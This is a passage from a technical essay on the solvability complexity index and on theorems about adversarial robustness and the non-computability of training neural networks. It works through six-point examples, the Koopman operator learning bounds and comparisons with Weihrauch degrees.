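Reading x to finite precision gives the same values as reading single entries, since a good enough approximation of x reveals any chosen digit, and finitely many digits give an approximation. A BSS machine that stores x exactly can decide whether a 1 occurs by testing whether x > 0. It can also compare x with every finite decimal in turn, and will find a match if there are only finitely many 1s. If there are infinitely many, the search never ends, and an argument like the one for the Cantor set shows that no BSS machine can decide whether there are finitely many 1s. A general algorithm that reads x exactly has the entire sequence and may apply the target function directly.

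The last row also shows why the values for programs hold only for towers of Turing machines. A program's text can be encoded as a single whole number. A general algorithm that reads this number can apply any function to it, including one that equals 1 exactly when the program stops. The halting problem therefore has SCI 0 for general algorithms.

### From Newton's method to infinite matrices

Towers of limits predate the solvability complexity index. Newton's method can fail to find a root of a polynomial. For f(z) = z³ − 2z + 2, it sends 0 to 1 and 1 back to 0, and starting points close enough to 0 approach the same cycle. According to Ben-Artzi and colleagues, this defect led Smale to ask: "Is there any purely iterative generally convergent algorithm for polynomial zero finding?" A purely iterative algorithm repeatedly applies one rational formula that depends on the polynomial's coefficients.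 It is generally convergent if it finds a root for almost every polynomial and almost every starting point. Smale conjectured that no such algorithm exists.

Curtis McMullen proved that such an algorithm exists for degree three but not for any higher degree. Peter Doyle and McMullen then showed that equations of degree four and five can be solved by combining several iterations, each with its own limit. Ben-Artzi and colleagues describe both solutions as towers of height 3. The obstacle here is the restriction to rational formulas rather than missing information. An algorithm that can also take radicals needs only one limit for any degree, and a general algorithm needs none, since it can read all the coefficients.

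In 2011, Hansen brought the idea to infinite matrices and introduced the SCI. The spectrum of an infinite matrix A is the set of numbers λ for which A − λI has no bounded inverse. For a finite matrix, these numbers are the eigenvalues. One natural method, which computes the eigenvalues of the top left n × n corner of A as n grows, can converge to the wrong set. For example, if A has 1s directly below the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, the only eigenvalue of every finite corner is 0, but the spectrum of A consists of all complex numbers of absolute value at most 1.

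Hansen found a way to compute spectra with three limits, and Ben-Artzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that general infinite matrices need all three, whatever operations the algorithm may use. Self-adjoint matrices, which equal their own conjugate transpose, need exactly two, and one is enough if their non-zero entries are also all on the diagonal or directly beside it. Infinite systems of linear equations need two limits in general, but only one if the matrix entries decay away from the diagonal at a known rate.

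These towers use ordinary arithmetic, and computing each output takes time polynomial in the number of entries read. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. An algorithm that could guarantee an error below any tolerance would solve the problem in one limit, so no algorithm can give this guarantee for every input in a class whose SCI is 2 or more. The spectrum of a particular matrix may still be easy to find, as in the example with 1s below the diagonal.

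Ben-Artzi and colleagues also built one framework that covers infinite matrices, yes-or-no questions from logic, and the results of McMullen and Doyle. They present this framework as an answer to a problem that Blum, Shub and Smale had posed about computing with limits.

### The arithmetical hierarchy and Weihrauch degrees

Logicians have long had a classification that looks very similar, the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions about whole numbers by the quantifiers needed to state them. "There is a number of steps after which p stops" begins with "there is" and belongs to Σ_1. "For every N there are an input above N and a number of steps after which p stops on it" begins with "for every", switches once to "there are", and belongs to Π_2. Each block of quantifiers of the same kind requires one limit. Bastounis and colleagues note that the classes of the two hierarchies coincide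 for Turing machines and questions about membership in a set of whole numbers.

For such questions, the SCI adds only a new name. It adds more when the input is an infinite matrix or a real number, when the answer is a set or a vector rather than "yes" or "no", or when the algorithm is limited to certain information or operations. Even then, it overlaps with earlier work. Colbrook's *On the computation of geometric features of spectra of linear operators* (2019) links it, in a special case, to the Baire hierarchy, which sorts functions by how many successive limits it takes to build them from continuous ones.

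Weihrauch degrees, from computable analysis, are the closest alternative for real-valued data. A problem f is Weihrauch reducible to a problem g if a computer can turn any input for f into an input for g, obtain one solution of g, and turn that solution into one of f. The inputs and outputs are infinite strings of approximations, so the computer never receives a real number exactly. Sorg defines the Weihrauch-SCI rank of a problem as the least k for which the problem reduces to taking k successive limits, so a problem has rank 0 exactly when it is computable.

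Sorg shows that, for general algorithms, the Weihrauch-SCI rank and the SCI can be as far apart as possible. Some sets of complex numbers can't be produced from open sets by any countable sequence of unions, intersections and complements. If an algorithm may read a number z exactly, deciding whether z belongs to such a set has SCI 0, because a general algorithm may apply any function to z. The same problem has infinite Weihrauch-SCI rank. A low SCI for general algorithms therefore doesn't imply that any computer could solve the problem, even by taking limits.

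Another objection applies to towers made of real programs if every algorithm in a tower may be a separate program. For any yes-or-no question about whole numbers, let the nth program contain a table of the right answers for the inputs 1 to n and output "no" for all larger inputs. Each is an ordinary program, and for any given input all but finitely many are right. Every such question would then have an SCI of at most 1, including whether a program stops on infinitely many inputs. But nobody could write down the programs one after another without already knowing the answers. Sorg proves a more elaborate version of this result for towers of height 2.

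The remedy is to require a single program that receives the indices n₁, n₂, … along with the input. Bastounis and colleagues define their towers of Turing machines this way, and the argument above about a program G also relied on this requirement. Sorg proves that the height of the smallest tower equals the Weihrauch-SCI rank when this requirement holds and inputs are given as approximations. He concludes that a statement such as "this problem has SCI 2" is incomplete unless one also specifies what the algorithm may read and what it may do with that information.

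The criticism affects upper bounds much more than lower bounds. If even general algorithms cannot solve a problem in one limit, the freedom that Sorg objects to makes the lower bound stronger, because restricting the algorithms cannot reduce the number of limits needed. These lower bounds are not trivial, since Sorg gives yes-or-no questions about infinite matrices of 0s and 1s whose SCI for general algorithms is exactly m, for every m ≥ 1. An upper bound, however, means little until someone states which machine carries out the tower. The SCI also doesn't measure running time, so a problem with SCI 0 may still take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

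### Dynamical systems built to defeat a learner

*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) applies this way of counting limits to learning from data. It proves lower bounds and gives algorithms that match them. The adversary here is an entire dynamical system, constructed so that a learner who observes it fails, whereas in the rest of the subject an adversary perturbs the input of a trained classifier.

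The learner sees pairs of states (x, F(x)), where F is an unknown rule that moves the system forward one time step. For any measurable quantity g, such as temperature, the Koopman operator K gives its value one step later: (Kg)(x) = g(F(x)). K is linear even if F is not, so one can study a complicated system through the spectrum of K, but this means working with what is in effect an infinite matrix. If Kφ = λφ for some quantity φ, then each time step multiplies φ by λ. The absolute value of λ gives the rate of growth or decay, and its angle gives the frequency of oscillation.

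Some properties of such a system take only one limit to learn. Its average energy, for example, is the limit of the running average as observation time grows, provided that a single trajectory is typical of the whole system. Finding the regions that evolve independently of one another requires these long-term averages for more and more measured quantities, which takes a second limit. Colbrook and colleagues point out that one typically cannot combine the two limits into one, or use the data to choose the balance between observing for longer and measuring more quantities.

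For the spectrum of K, they identify conditions, common in physical systems, under which their algorithms converge and also output error bounds. Without these conditions, no sequence of algorithms with a single limit learns every system in the class, even with randomness and unlimited perfect data. To prove this, they alter a system's behaviour while keeping it consistent with the data, much as the proof about infinitely many 1s alters only entries that the algorithm has not read. The chance of success cannot exceed 50%, and the failures occur even for smooth systems on simple low-dimensional surfaces.

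The lower bounds also guided the design of the algorithms. The most widely used approach replaces K with a finite matrix and computes its eigenvalues, which carries the same risk as truncating an infinite matrix. On the Duffing oscillator, a standard test case, Colbrook and colleagues found that this approach produced many spurious eigenvalues and did not converge as the matrix grew. Their own method, which searches directly for numbers λ and quantities φ that make Kφ − λφ small, converged on the same data. The size of Kφ − λφ shows how far each result is from an exact eigenvalue, so the user can check it without knowing the true spectrum.

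Some of the problems covered by the theorems become solvable once the learner takes several limits in the right order, so the University of Cambridge's account of the work is too broad when it describes problems that AI cannot reliably solve "no matter how much data it's given". The theorems also concern whole classes of systems, so they don't show that any particular ocean or brain is impossible to learn.

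## Robust networks that exist but that a fixed architecture cannot supply

In the toy example with the measured quantity a, the networks the algorithm could choose from always included a good one, and the difficulty was to find it. Training can also fail simply because the set of networks it searches contains no robust one. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this happens on certain two-class problems for every architecture fixed in advance, even though a robust and accurate network of another size exists. They circulated the theorem in 2021 and published it in a journal in November 2025.

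### What the theorem states

The inputs are points of the cube [0, 1]^d, where d is at least 2, and a function f gives each of them its true label, 0 or 1. A distribution D supplies r training inputs and s validation inputs, which serve to test the network after training. The network has N_1, …, N_(L−1) neurons in its hidden layers, and P stands for the product

P = (N_1 + 1)(N_2 + 1) … (N_(L−1) + 1).

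The theorem provides a constant C and infinitely many functions f. For each f and each ε > 0, it provides infinitely many distributions D that work against every architecture. Choose a whole number q and a failure probability α, and suppose that

r + s ≥ C · max{α^(−3), (qP)^(3/2)}.

Then, with probability above 1 − α:

- Some network with this architecture has the lowest possible training cost and is correct at every training and validation input.
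- For every network with this architecture, a single perturbation smaller than ε makes it wrong at q or more of these inputs.
- Some ReLU network of another size is correct everywhere within distance (C · max(r, s)/α)^(−4) of each of these inputs.

The perturbation is "universal" in that the same change works at all q inputs, and it alters at most two coordinates. An output is "wrong" if it differs from the true label by at least 1/2. Applying a threshold or any other monotonic function to the output does not help.

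Bastounis and colleagues call the accurate network a case of "great generalisability", but the theorem only guarantees that it exists. Training might find another network with the same cost that mislabels some of the validation inputs. In their editorial *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026) summarise the theorem as showing that each architecture fails on a "specially constructed training set". The theorem is somewhat stronger, because the training inputs are random draws and a single distribution makes every architecture fail, given enough draws.

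### Six points

In the proof, the true label depends only on the first coordinate x₁. In the simplest case, it is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up to a whole number, is odd, and 0 if it is even. With d = 2, this divides the square into vertical stripes. The label is 0 for x₁ between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on, in ever narrower stripes towards the left edge. The kth sample point lies in the kth stripe, at x₁ = 2/(2k + 1). Its second coordinate x₂ is 0 if k is odd and a small number δ if k is even. (The other functions and distributions in the theorem come from rescaling the stripes and moving the points within them.)

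| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/7 | 2/9 | 2/11 | 2/13 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | δ | 0 | δ | 0 | δ |
| True label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, x₂)/δ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same after x₂ drops to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network φ(x) = max(0, x₂)/δ has one hidden neuron and labels all six points correctly. It relies entirely on x₂, which matches the label at the sample points but does not affect it, like the blue line on the fire trucks. Lowering x₂ by δ therefore changes every output of 1 to 0, although the true labels stay the same. The proof chooses δ after ε, so this shift can be arbitrarily small.

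Changing the weights does not solve the problem. The output of a one-neuron network can only rise or only fall along the line x₂ = 0. An accurate network has an output below 1/2 at points 1, 3 and 5, which lie on that line, so its output is also below 1/2 everywhere between them. The same tiny shift moves points 2 and 4 onto this segment by lowering x₂ to 0, so every accurate one-neuron network misclassifies the shifted points.

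A larger network can read x₁ instead. For u > v, the expression

[max(0, u − x₁) − max(0, v − x₁)] / (u − v)

is 0 for x₁ above u, 1 for x₁ below v, and a straight ramp in between. Subtracting a second ramp further to the left turns this into a bump, which takes four neurons. Three bumps, centred on points 2, 4 and 6, make a network with twelve neurons that labels all six points correctly. Its output is exactly 0 or 1 as long as x₁ stays within 1/756 of its value at a sample point.

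This radius comes from a general bound by Bastounis and colleagues, who show that the true label is constant within 1/((4K + 3)(4K + 4)) of each of the first K points. For K = 6, this distance is 1/(27 · 28) = 1/756. The bound covers all versions of the construction and is conservative here, since the stripe edge nearest to point 6 is 1/91 away. The larger network's output does not depend on x₂, so the network withstands the shift by δ even if δ exceeds 1/756.

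### Adversarial training within the same architecture

Adversarial training tries to minimise the average, over the training inputs x, of

max over permitted z of cost(φ(x + z), f(x)),

the worst cost that a permitted perturbation z can cause. This changes which network in the set comes out best, but the set itself stays the same, and the theorem covers every network in it. For the same reason, no other cost function can help. A penalty on large weights, for instance, might well exclude max(0, x₂)/δ, whose weight 1/δ is enormous, but no accurate and robust one-neuron network could take its place.

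In the example, a one-neuron network that keeps its labels when x₂ drops to 0 can get at most four of the six points right. The network max(0, 1 − x₁), which assigns label 1 when its output exceeds 1/2, mislabels only points 3 and 5. Adversarial training could therefore replace a network that is right at all six points, but that an attack of size δ can fool at each point, with one that is right at four points with or without the attack. That may be a good trade, but Bastounis and colleagues conclude that on these problems adversarial training reduces accuracy if it increases robustness.

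### Why the number of samples depends on the layer widths

The label a network assigns can change at most P times along a straight line. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at most once along the line, so N_1 neurons divide it into at most N_1 + 1 pieces on which the layer's output is affine. The second layer divides each of these into at most N_2 + 1 pieces, and so on, giving at most P pieces in total. On each piece the network's output is affine and crosses 1/2 at most once. In the six-point example the label has to change five times. A single hidden layer with three neurons fails because it gives at most four pieces, but four neurons followed by a threshold are enough.

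If a line contains 3mP points with alternating labels, one piece contains at least 3m of them, and the network is wrong at m or more of those. The proof takes m = 2q because the even-numbered and odd-numbered points need slightly different perturbations, and with 2q failures, at least one of the two groups has q or more.

The exponent 3/2 comes from the way the proof draws the points. Points 2j − 1 and 2j have equal probabilities, proportional to j^(−3/2). These probabilities fall slowly enough that n draws very probably yield at least a constant times n^(2/3) different points. When these points are sorted by x₁, at least a fifth of the neighbouring pairs almost certainly have different labels. The number of label changes therefore grows like n^(2/3), and it exceeds a given multiple of qP once n exceeds a multiple of (qP)^(3/2).

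More data thus makes the problem worse for a fixed architecture. The theorem allows a single validation input and any number of training inputs, in which case nearly all the failures occur next to training inputs.

However, the theorem applies only to very large data sets. The proof's conditions on C make it at least about four million. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, P is 10,201 and P^(3/2) is about a million, so the theorem requires some four trillion inputs to guarantee even one failure. SqueezeNet's training set, at about a million images, is smaller than C itself. The constant is clearly very loose, since six points are enough to defeat one neuron and the formula gives 11 million. A more careful proof could reduce C, but the theorem would still require more samples for larger networks.

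Even then, the failures may be rare. In the stripes example, a single hidden layer with 100 neurons can use x₁ to label the first 100 points correctly, with a robustness radius of up to 1/20,301. These points account for about 89% of all draws. The theorem guarantees failures among the remaining 11%, where the stripes are narrower still. It shows that a fixed architecture cannot be robust at every sampled point, but it does not show that the architecture is fragile at most of them.

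### Robust networks when size is unlimited

The stripes are one family of problems. Liu and Hansen (2025) prove in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* that accurate and robust networks exist for classification in general if the size of the network is unlimited.

They first needed a suitable measure of robustness. The usual one is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. This constant is infinite for every function that jumps from one label to another on a connected set of inputs, so it cannot distinguish a classifier with one clean boundary from one that is unstable everywhere. Liu and Hansen instead let h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and define the class stability of f on a bounded set M as

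S(f) = ∫ h(x) dx over M.

For the sign function on the interval from −1 to 1, h(x) = |x| and the class stability is 1. If the sign is flipped at all irrational numbers, every input has differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to it, so the class stability is 0. If the sign is flipped only at 0.5 and −0.5, the integral comes to 3/8, not the 0.5 given in the paper. Changing the label at two isolated points therefore lowers the class stability by more than half, which seems harsh if no input ever lands exactly on them. A second version of the measure ignores label changes on sets of zero volume, and all three functions then score 1.

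Both versions are averages, so a high value does not guarantee robustness at any particular input. They also weight all parts of M equally, even though photographs occupy a tiny part of the set of all possible pixel values. Moving the step of the sign function from 0 to −1/2 raises its class stability from 1 to 5/4, but this does not improve robustness in practice if most of the data lie near −1/2.

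By the first existence theorem, for any ε > 0, some network correctly labels every input that lies in a bounded region and is more than ε from the decision boundary. One hidden layer is enough if its width is unlimited, as is a width of d + c + 2, where c is the number of classes, if the depth is unlimited. The proof uses ideal scores, in which the correct class gets h(x) and all others get 0. These scores are continuous, so by the Universal Approximation Theorem some network has scores within ε/2 of them. Where h(x) exceeds ε, this network gives the correct class a score above ε/2 and every other class a score below it, so it picks the correct class.

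This also gives a robustness radius. If x is at distance h(x) from the boundary, every input closer to x than h(x) − ε has the same true label as x and is more than ε from the boundary, so the network labels it correctly. The network is therefore robust at almost the largest radius that accuracy permits. Liu and Hansen point out that standard training does not fit the network to these scores, because it compares the network's outputs with the labels rather than with distances to the boundary.

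The second theorem covers any classification function f that is measurable, a very mild condition. For any finite set of inputs away from the boundary and any ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer that classifies those inputs correctly, errs only on a set of arbitrarily small volume, and has a class stability (in the version that ignores sets of zero volume) at most ε below that of f.

These results are consistent with the theorem on fixed architectures, even though the stripes also lie in a bounded region. For ε = 0.0001, only the 70 widest stripes contain any inputs more than ε from an edge, and about 70 neurons in one hidden layer are enough to label those inputs correctly. For ε = 0.000001, it takes about 700. A suitable network exists for each ε, but the random draws keep producing points in narrower stripes, so no single size is enough for all samples. Liu and Hansen expect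 a similar problem on unbounded sets of inputs, where the network may have to change size with the input. They call it a big open problem whether an algorithm can choose a suitable network for each input.

### Does the theorem explain the fragility of real networks?

Bastounis and colleagues describe their functions as basic, which is true in the sense that a formula with one division and one rounding defines them. But the argument from counting pieces requires classes that alternate in infinitely many ever thinner layers, and nobody has shown that the classes of natural images do this. The feature x₂ in the example seems more relevant to practice, since it predicts the label very well but a tiny change destroys it.

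Practitioners also enlarge their networks as data sets grow, and the theorem does not apply as long as P^(3/2) remains larger than the number of samples. Other work suggests that size helps robustness. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) averages class stability over the data distribution instead of over volume. It assumes that some of the labels are noisy and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any function without steep slopes is nearly constant across most of the data. Suppose a classifier with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions better than the noise should allow. If p is at least n and d is large, its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)). With about as many parameters as data points, this bound shrinks like 1/√d, and preventing this requires about nd parameters. For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, with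 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million parameters.

This result does not need a specially built labelling function. If the data form a single isoperimetric cloud, however, the same concentration effect keeps the decision boundary close to most inputs for any classifier that uses both labels often, no matter how large the network is. The bound is therefore most informative for data that form several such clouds, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to these.

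Experiments by von Berg and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training data. Class stability increased with width and then levelled off. The measurements are upper bounds, because the researchers recorded the smallest perturbation that made their attack succeed, and a better attack might need less. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 50%, far below that of good classifiers, so it is uncertain how far the trend applies to them.

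Allowing larger networks does not ensure that training finds a robust one. The set of networks with twelve hidden neurons contains the robust network for the six points, but it also contains max(0, x₂)/δ, since eleven of the neurons can have zero weights. Both have zero training cost, so minimising that cost does not favour the robust one. Adversarial training now has a robust network to find, but it may not find it. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether robust networks of variable size are approximate minimisers of a training problem that takes perturbations into account, and whether an algorithm could solve such a problem. In related work, García Trillos, Kim and Jacobs have proved that optimal classifiers exist for three common models of adversarial training, but Bungert and colleagues note that how to extend this to families of neural networks is an open question.

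The theorem on fixed architectures resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that every learning algorithm fails on some classification task. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the task depends on the algorithm, and another algorithm may succeed on it. In the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues, every training procedure with a fixed architecture fails on the same task. The learner in the no-free-lunch theorem mislabels new inputs because it has seen too little data, whereas here a network can be right at all the validation inputs and still not be robust. Bastounis and colleagues call their statements "much stronger" for these reasons. But their statements are also narrower, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to all learning algorithms, including those that choose the size of the network after seeing the data.

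The theorem concerns which networks a set contains, and its proof uses no model of computation. Bastounis and colleagues write that accurate and stable networks exist but that "modern algorithms do not compute them". On these problems, that is true only because the algorithms search a set that contains no such network. The proof gives an explicit formula for the robust network, and a short program could write down its weights if given the positions of the stripes. Different difficulties arise when the set does contain a robust network. It may be impossible to tell from the data which network it is. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for standard training. And if the algorithm can read the training inputs only to finite precision, it may be unable to compute even an approximate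 minimiser of the training cost.

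## Approximate minimisers that no algorithm can compute

Training rarely reaches the lowest possible cost, and in practice it only needs to find an approximate minimiser, a network whose training cost is within a tolerance ε of the lowest cost attainable in its class. Such a network always exists, because costs are never negative and some network in the class must come within ε of their greatest lower bound. Bastounis and colleagues prove that an algorithm may still be unable to compute one if it can read the training inputs only to finite precision (Theorem 3.5 in the 2025 journal version, Theorem 3.4 in the preprint).

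### What the theorem states

The algorithm Γ receives r training inputs x^1, …, x^r through an oracle that supplies their coordinates to any finite precision. It only has to output r numbers close to φ(x^1), …, φ(x^r), where φ may be any approximate minimiser, rather than a network. If no algorithm can do this, then no algorithm can compute the weights of an approximate minimiser either, because the weights could be used to evaluate the network at the training inputs.

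The cost function has to limit the worst error. The theorem requires a second tolerance ε̂, below 1/2, such that every output is within ε̂ of its label whenever the cost is at most ε. For the mean square error, ε̂ = √(rε) works, because one squared error is at most r times the average. With r = 6 training inputs and ε = 1/600, ε̂ is 0.1. For cross-entropy, another common cost function, ε̂ = 1 − e^(−rε) works. In both cases, ε has to shrink like 1/r as the data set grows, so the condition concerns training that fits every point, not just most of them.

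The true labels come from the stripes of the theorem on fixed architectures, and P is again the product (N_1 + 1) … (N_(L−1) + 1). Choose

- any number of layers L ≥ 2 and any widths for the hidden layers,
- any number of training inputs r ≥ 3P,
- any ε > 0, any ε̂ between 0 and 1/2, and any cost function that meets the condition above,
- any randomised algorithm Γ and any probability p below 1/2.

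Then there are uncountably many training sets on which, with probability above p,

‖Γ(x^1, …, x^r) − (φ(x^1), …, φ(x^r))‖ ≥ 1/4 − 3ε̂/4

for every approximate minimiser φ. When ε̂ is 0.1, the algorithm therefore misses by at least 0.175. If ε̂ is 1/3 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the inequality is trivial, but the proof gives every failure size below 1/4 − ε̂/2, which is positive for all permitted ε̂.

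The condition on the number of inputs is much milder than in the theorem on fixed architectures. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, 3P is 30,603, about half the size of the MNIST training set, whereas the other theorem requires about four trillion inputs. But P grows quickly with depth, and for ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each it is about 10^20, larger than any data set.

In the theorem on fixed architectures, every architecture fails on the same distribution. Here, the training sets must depend on the algorithm, because for any single training set there is an algorithm that just prints the right numbers.

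### The proof on six points

The six points used earlier are enough to show how the proof works. Their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and their second coordinate is 0 at points 1, 3 and 5 and δ at points 2, 4 and 6. The class contains the networks with one hidden neuron, so P = 2 and the six points just meet the condition r ≥ 3P. The points are fixed except for δ, which the algorithm has to read.

Suppose first that δ = 0, so that all six points lie on one line. The output of a one-neuron network has at most one bend along this line, so at least three neighbouring points lie on the same straight piece. Their labels are 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1. The middle output lies between the outer two, so the three outputs cannot all be on the same side of 1/2 as their labels. At least one of them therefore misses its label by 1/2 or more, whatever the weights are.

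If δ is positive, however small, the network max(0, x₂)/δ fits all six labels exactly and has zero cost. Every approximate minimiser then has a cost of at most ε, so all its outputs are within ε̂ of the labels. The outputs of any approximate minimiser for δ = 0 therefore differ from those of any approximate minimiser for δ > 0 by at least 1/2 − ε̂ at some point.

Suppose that a deterministic algorithm always came within less than half this distance of a correct answer. As in the proof that no algorithm can always decide whether x = 0, the oracle may give the same replies for δ = 0 and for some tiny positive δ, so the algorithm outputs the same six numbers. But no six numbers are that close to a correct answer in both cases. The same proof works for larger networks because the line has at most P straight pieces, so one of them contains at least three of the 3P points.

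The solvability complexity index is 1 on these six-point sets, because an algorithm that may revise its answer can start with a correct answer for δ = 0 and switch to the labels once a reading shows that δ is positive.

### Why the lowest cost jumps

Other researchers have found similar barriers throughout optimisation. In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) consider problems whose best solution depends on real-valued parameters. Under some technical conditions, if the best solutions on two sides of a boundary in the parameter space stay at least κ apart, no Turing machine can approximate the best solution everywhere with an error below κ/2.

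A simple example is to minimise y·x over all x between −1 and 1. The best x is −1 if y is positive and 1 if y is negative, so κ = 2, and an algorithm that reads y to finite precision cannot always find the best x with an error below 1. The lowest cost, −|y|, is still easy to compute, and so is an x that nearly achieves it, because every x is nearly optimal when y is close to 0. In their work on Smale's ninth problem, Bastounis and colleagues distinguish reaching a nearly optimal cost from coming close to a minimiser, and they study how to come close to a minimiser.

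The theorem on neural networks is more surprising because it requires only a nearly optimal cost. On the six points, the lowest attainable cost is itself discontinuous. With the mean square error, it is 0 for every positive δ and at least 1/24 for δ = 0. By contrast, *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) recalls that in its setting the minimum value is always computable, and so is the minimiser if it is unique.

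Training differs because the weights have no upper limit. The network max(0, x₂)/δ needs a weight of 1/δ, which grows without bound as δ approaches 0. Bastounis and colleagues do not examine what happens if one limits the weights, but it is easy to work out. Suppose that changing x₂ by t changes the output by at most S·t. Moving points 2, 4 and 6 onto the line then changes their outputs by at most Sδ, and on the line some label is missed by at least 1/2. Fitting all the labels to within ε̂ therefore requires

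S ≥ (1/2 − ε̂)/δ.

With ε̂ = 0.1 and S = 1,000, this is impossible when δ is below 0.0004. The lowest cost now rises steeply as δ shrinks, instead of jumping at δ = 0.

If the weights have a fixed bound and the cost function is continuous and computable, an algorithm can find an approximate minimiser. It lays a fine grid over the permitted weights, reads the data precisely enough, and picks a grid point with nearly the lowest computed cost. This would take far too long to be practical for a real network, but it eventually stops with a correct answer. A fixed penalty on the squares of the weights has the same effect, because very large weights then raise the cost too far above the minimum. But for tiny δ, the network with the lowest cost no longer fits the labels.

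### Random choices and local minima

In practice, training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so a theorem about deterministic algorithms alone would not cover it. Suppose that a randomised algorithm succeeded with probability 51% on every six-point set. For δ = 0 and exact replies, there is a precision k such that, with probability above 50%, the algorithm succeeds without requesting anything more precise. Now make δ positive but so small that the oracle may give the same replies up to precision k. The random choices that led to success for δ = 0 still produce the same outputs, which are now wrong, so the algorithm fails with probability above 50%, contradicting the assumption.

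An algorithm can succeed with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin and then printing either the labels or a correct answer for δ = 0. This is why the theorem covers every failure probability below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself.

For linear programs, Bastounis and colleagues found that an algorithm can do better if it is allowed to run forever sometimes. On the hard classes of inputs, algorithms that always stop cannot succeed with probability above 1/2, while the best possible probability for algorithms that may run forever is 2/3. For example, an algorithm can minimise y·x with probability 2/3 by choosing with equal probability to output −1, output 1, or read y more and more precisely until it knows the sign. If y is not 0, the search and one of the two guesses succeed. If y is 0, both guesses are right and the search runs forever.

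This trick does not work for the six points because it requires both guesses to be right in the borderline case, δ = 0, where the labels are a wrong answer. The argument about the 51% also holds for algorithms that do not always stop.

Local minima play no part in this theorem, although many people would blame them for a failure of training. At a local minimum, every small change of the weights raises the cost even though a much better network exists elsewhere. The proof covers general algorithms, which may perform any operation on what they have read. Bastounis and colleagues note that these are more powerful even than a machine that receives an approximate minimiser for every inexact data set it reads. Suppose that δ = 0 but the oracle, within its permitted error, returns 2^(−k) for the second coordinate of points 2, 4 and 6. A perfect optimiser fits these readings with the network 2^k·max(0,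 x₂) and outputs the six labels. This solves the optimisation problem exactly for the readings, but the answer is wrong for the true data.

### Existence proofs and algorithms

Bastounis and colleagues contrast their theorem with Hilbert's tenth problem, where a proof of existence does lead to an algorithm. Take a collection of polynomials with integer coefficients, and suppose that for each one there is a proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, either that it has an integer root or that it has none. Bastounis and colleagues explain that an algorithm can then find a root or report that there is none, provided that ZFC is consistent and what it proves about integers is true. The algorithm can go through all possible proofs one by one until it reaches one that settles the question. If that proof shows that a root exists, the algorithm then tries candidates until it finds one.

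Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can do this for all polynomials, so the axioms must leave some equations unsettled. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were only finitely many, an algorithm could store their answers in a table. Non-computability therefore limits what mathematicians can prove about polynomial equations. It does not prevent them from proving that approximate minimisers exist, because one short proof covers every training set, even though no algorithm can compute all the minimisers.

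The contrast is correct, but it depends largely on how the algorithm receives its input. An algorithm can read all of a polynomial with integer coefficients, which is a finite string, but it receives the training inputs only as approximations. If they were given as exact fractions, the existence of an approximate minimiser would lead to an algorithm for finding one here too, at least for the mean square error. Alfred Tarski's method decides statements about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. An algorithm could use it to determine the lowest attainable cost to any desired accuracy, then try networks with rational weights until one came within ε of that cost.

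The kind of machine matters less than how it receives δ. Lee and colleagues attribute their barriers to the way digital hardware approximates real numbers, and see this as a motivation for analog models such as the BSS machine. But such a machine helps only if it receives δ exactly, not if it has to obtain it from the oracle.

### From the theorem to "robust AI cannot be computed"

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that research has to establish which networks algorithms can compute, and how. They do not claim that no algorithm can produce a robust classifier. That stronger conclusion needs several further premises, most of which are doubtful or false.

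The argument assumes that differences in the training data, however small, can matter. This fails when the data lie on a fixed grid. If each second coordinate is a whole-number grey level divided by 255, then δ is either 0 or at least 1/255, and one request with k = 10 is enough to distinguish the two cases.

The argument also assumes that the algorithm's failures on the constructed training sets matter. An algorithm that ignores the second coordinates and always prints 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 is correct for every positive δ. When δ = 0, it still prints the true labels, but it fails in the sense of the theorem because no network in the class has these outputs. The uncountably many training sets on which it fails come from sliding the six points within their stripes while keeping δ exactly 0. If δ were drawn at random from an interval, this algorithm would almost surely never fail.

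Non-computability also doesn't always prevent people from solving the cases that matter. Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, and the computer-assisted proof relied on solving many linear programs with inexact input. Bastounis and colleagues show that this kind of problem is non-computable in general, but the proof succeeded because the particular programs it used could be solved.

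The most important gap is the assumption that the networks the algorithm cannot reliably compute are robust. In the theorem's hard cases, none of these networks is both accurate and robust. For positive δ, every approximate minimiser with one hidden neuron labels the six points correctly, so the shift of x₂ by δ described earlier defeats it, and δ can be arbitrarily small in the proof. For δ = 0, no network in the class fits the training labels.

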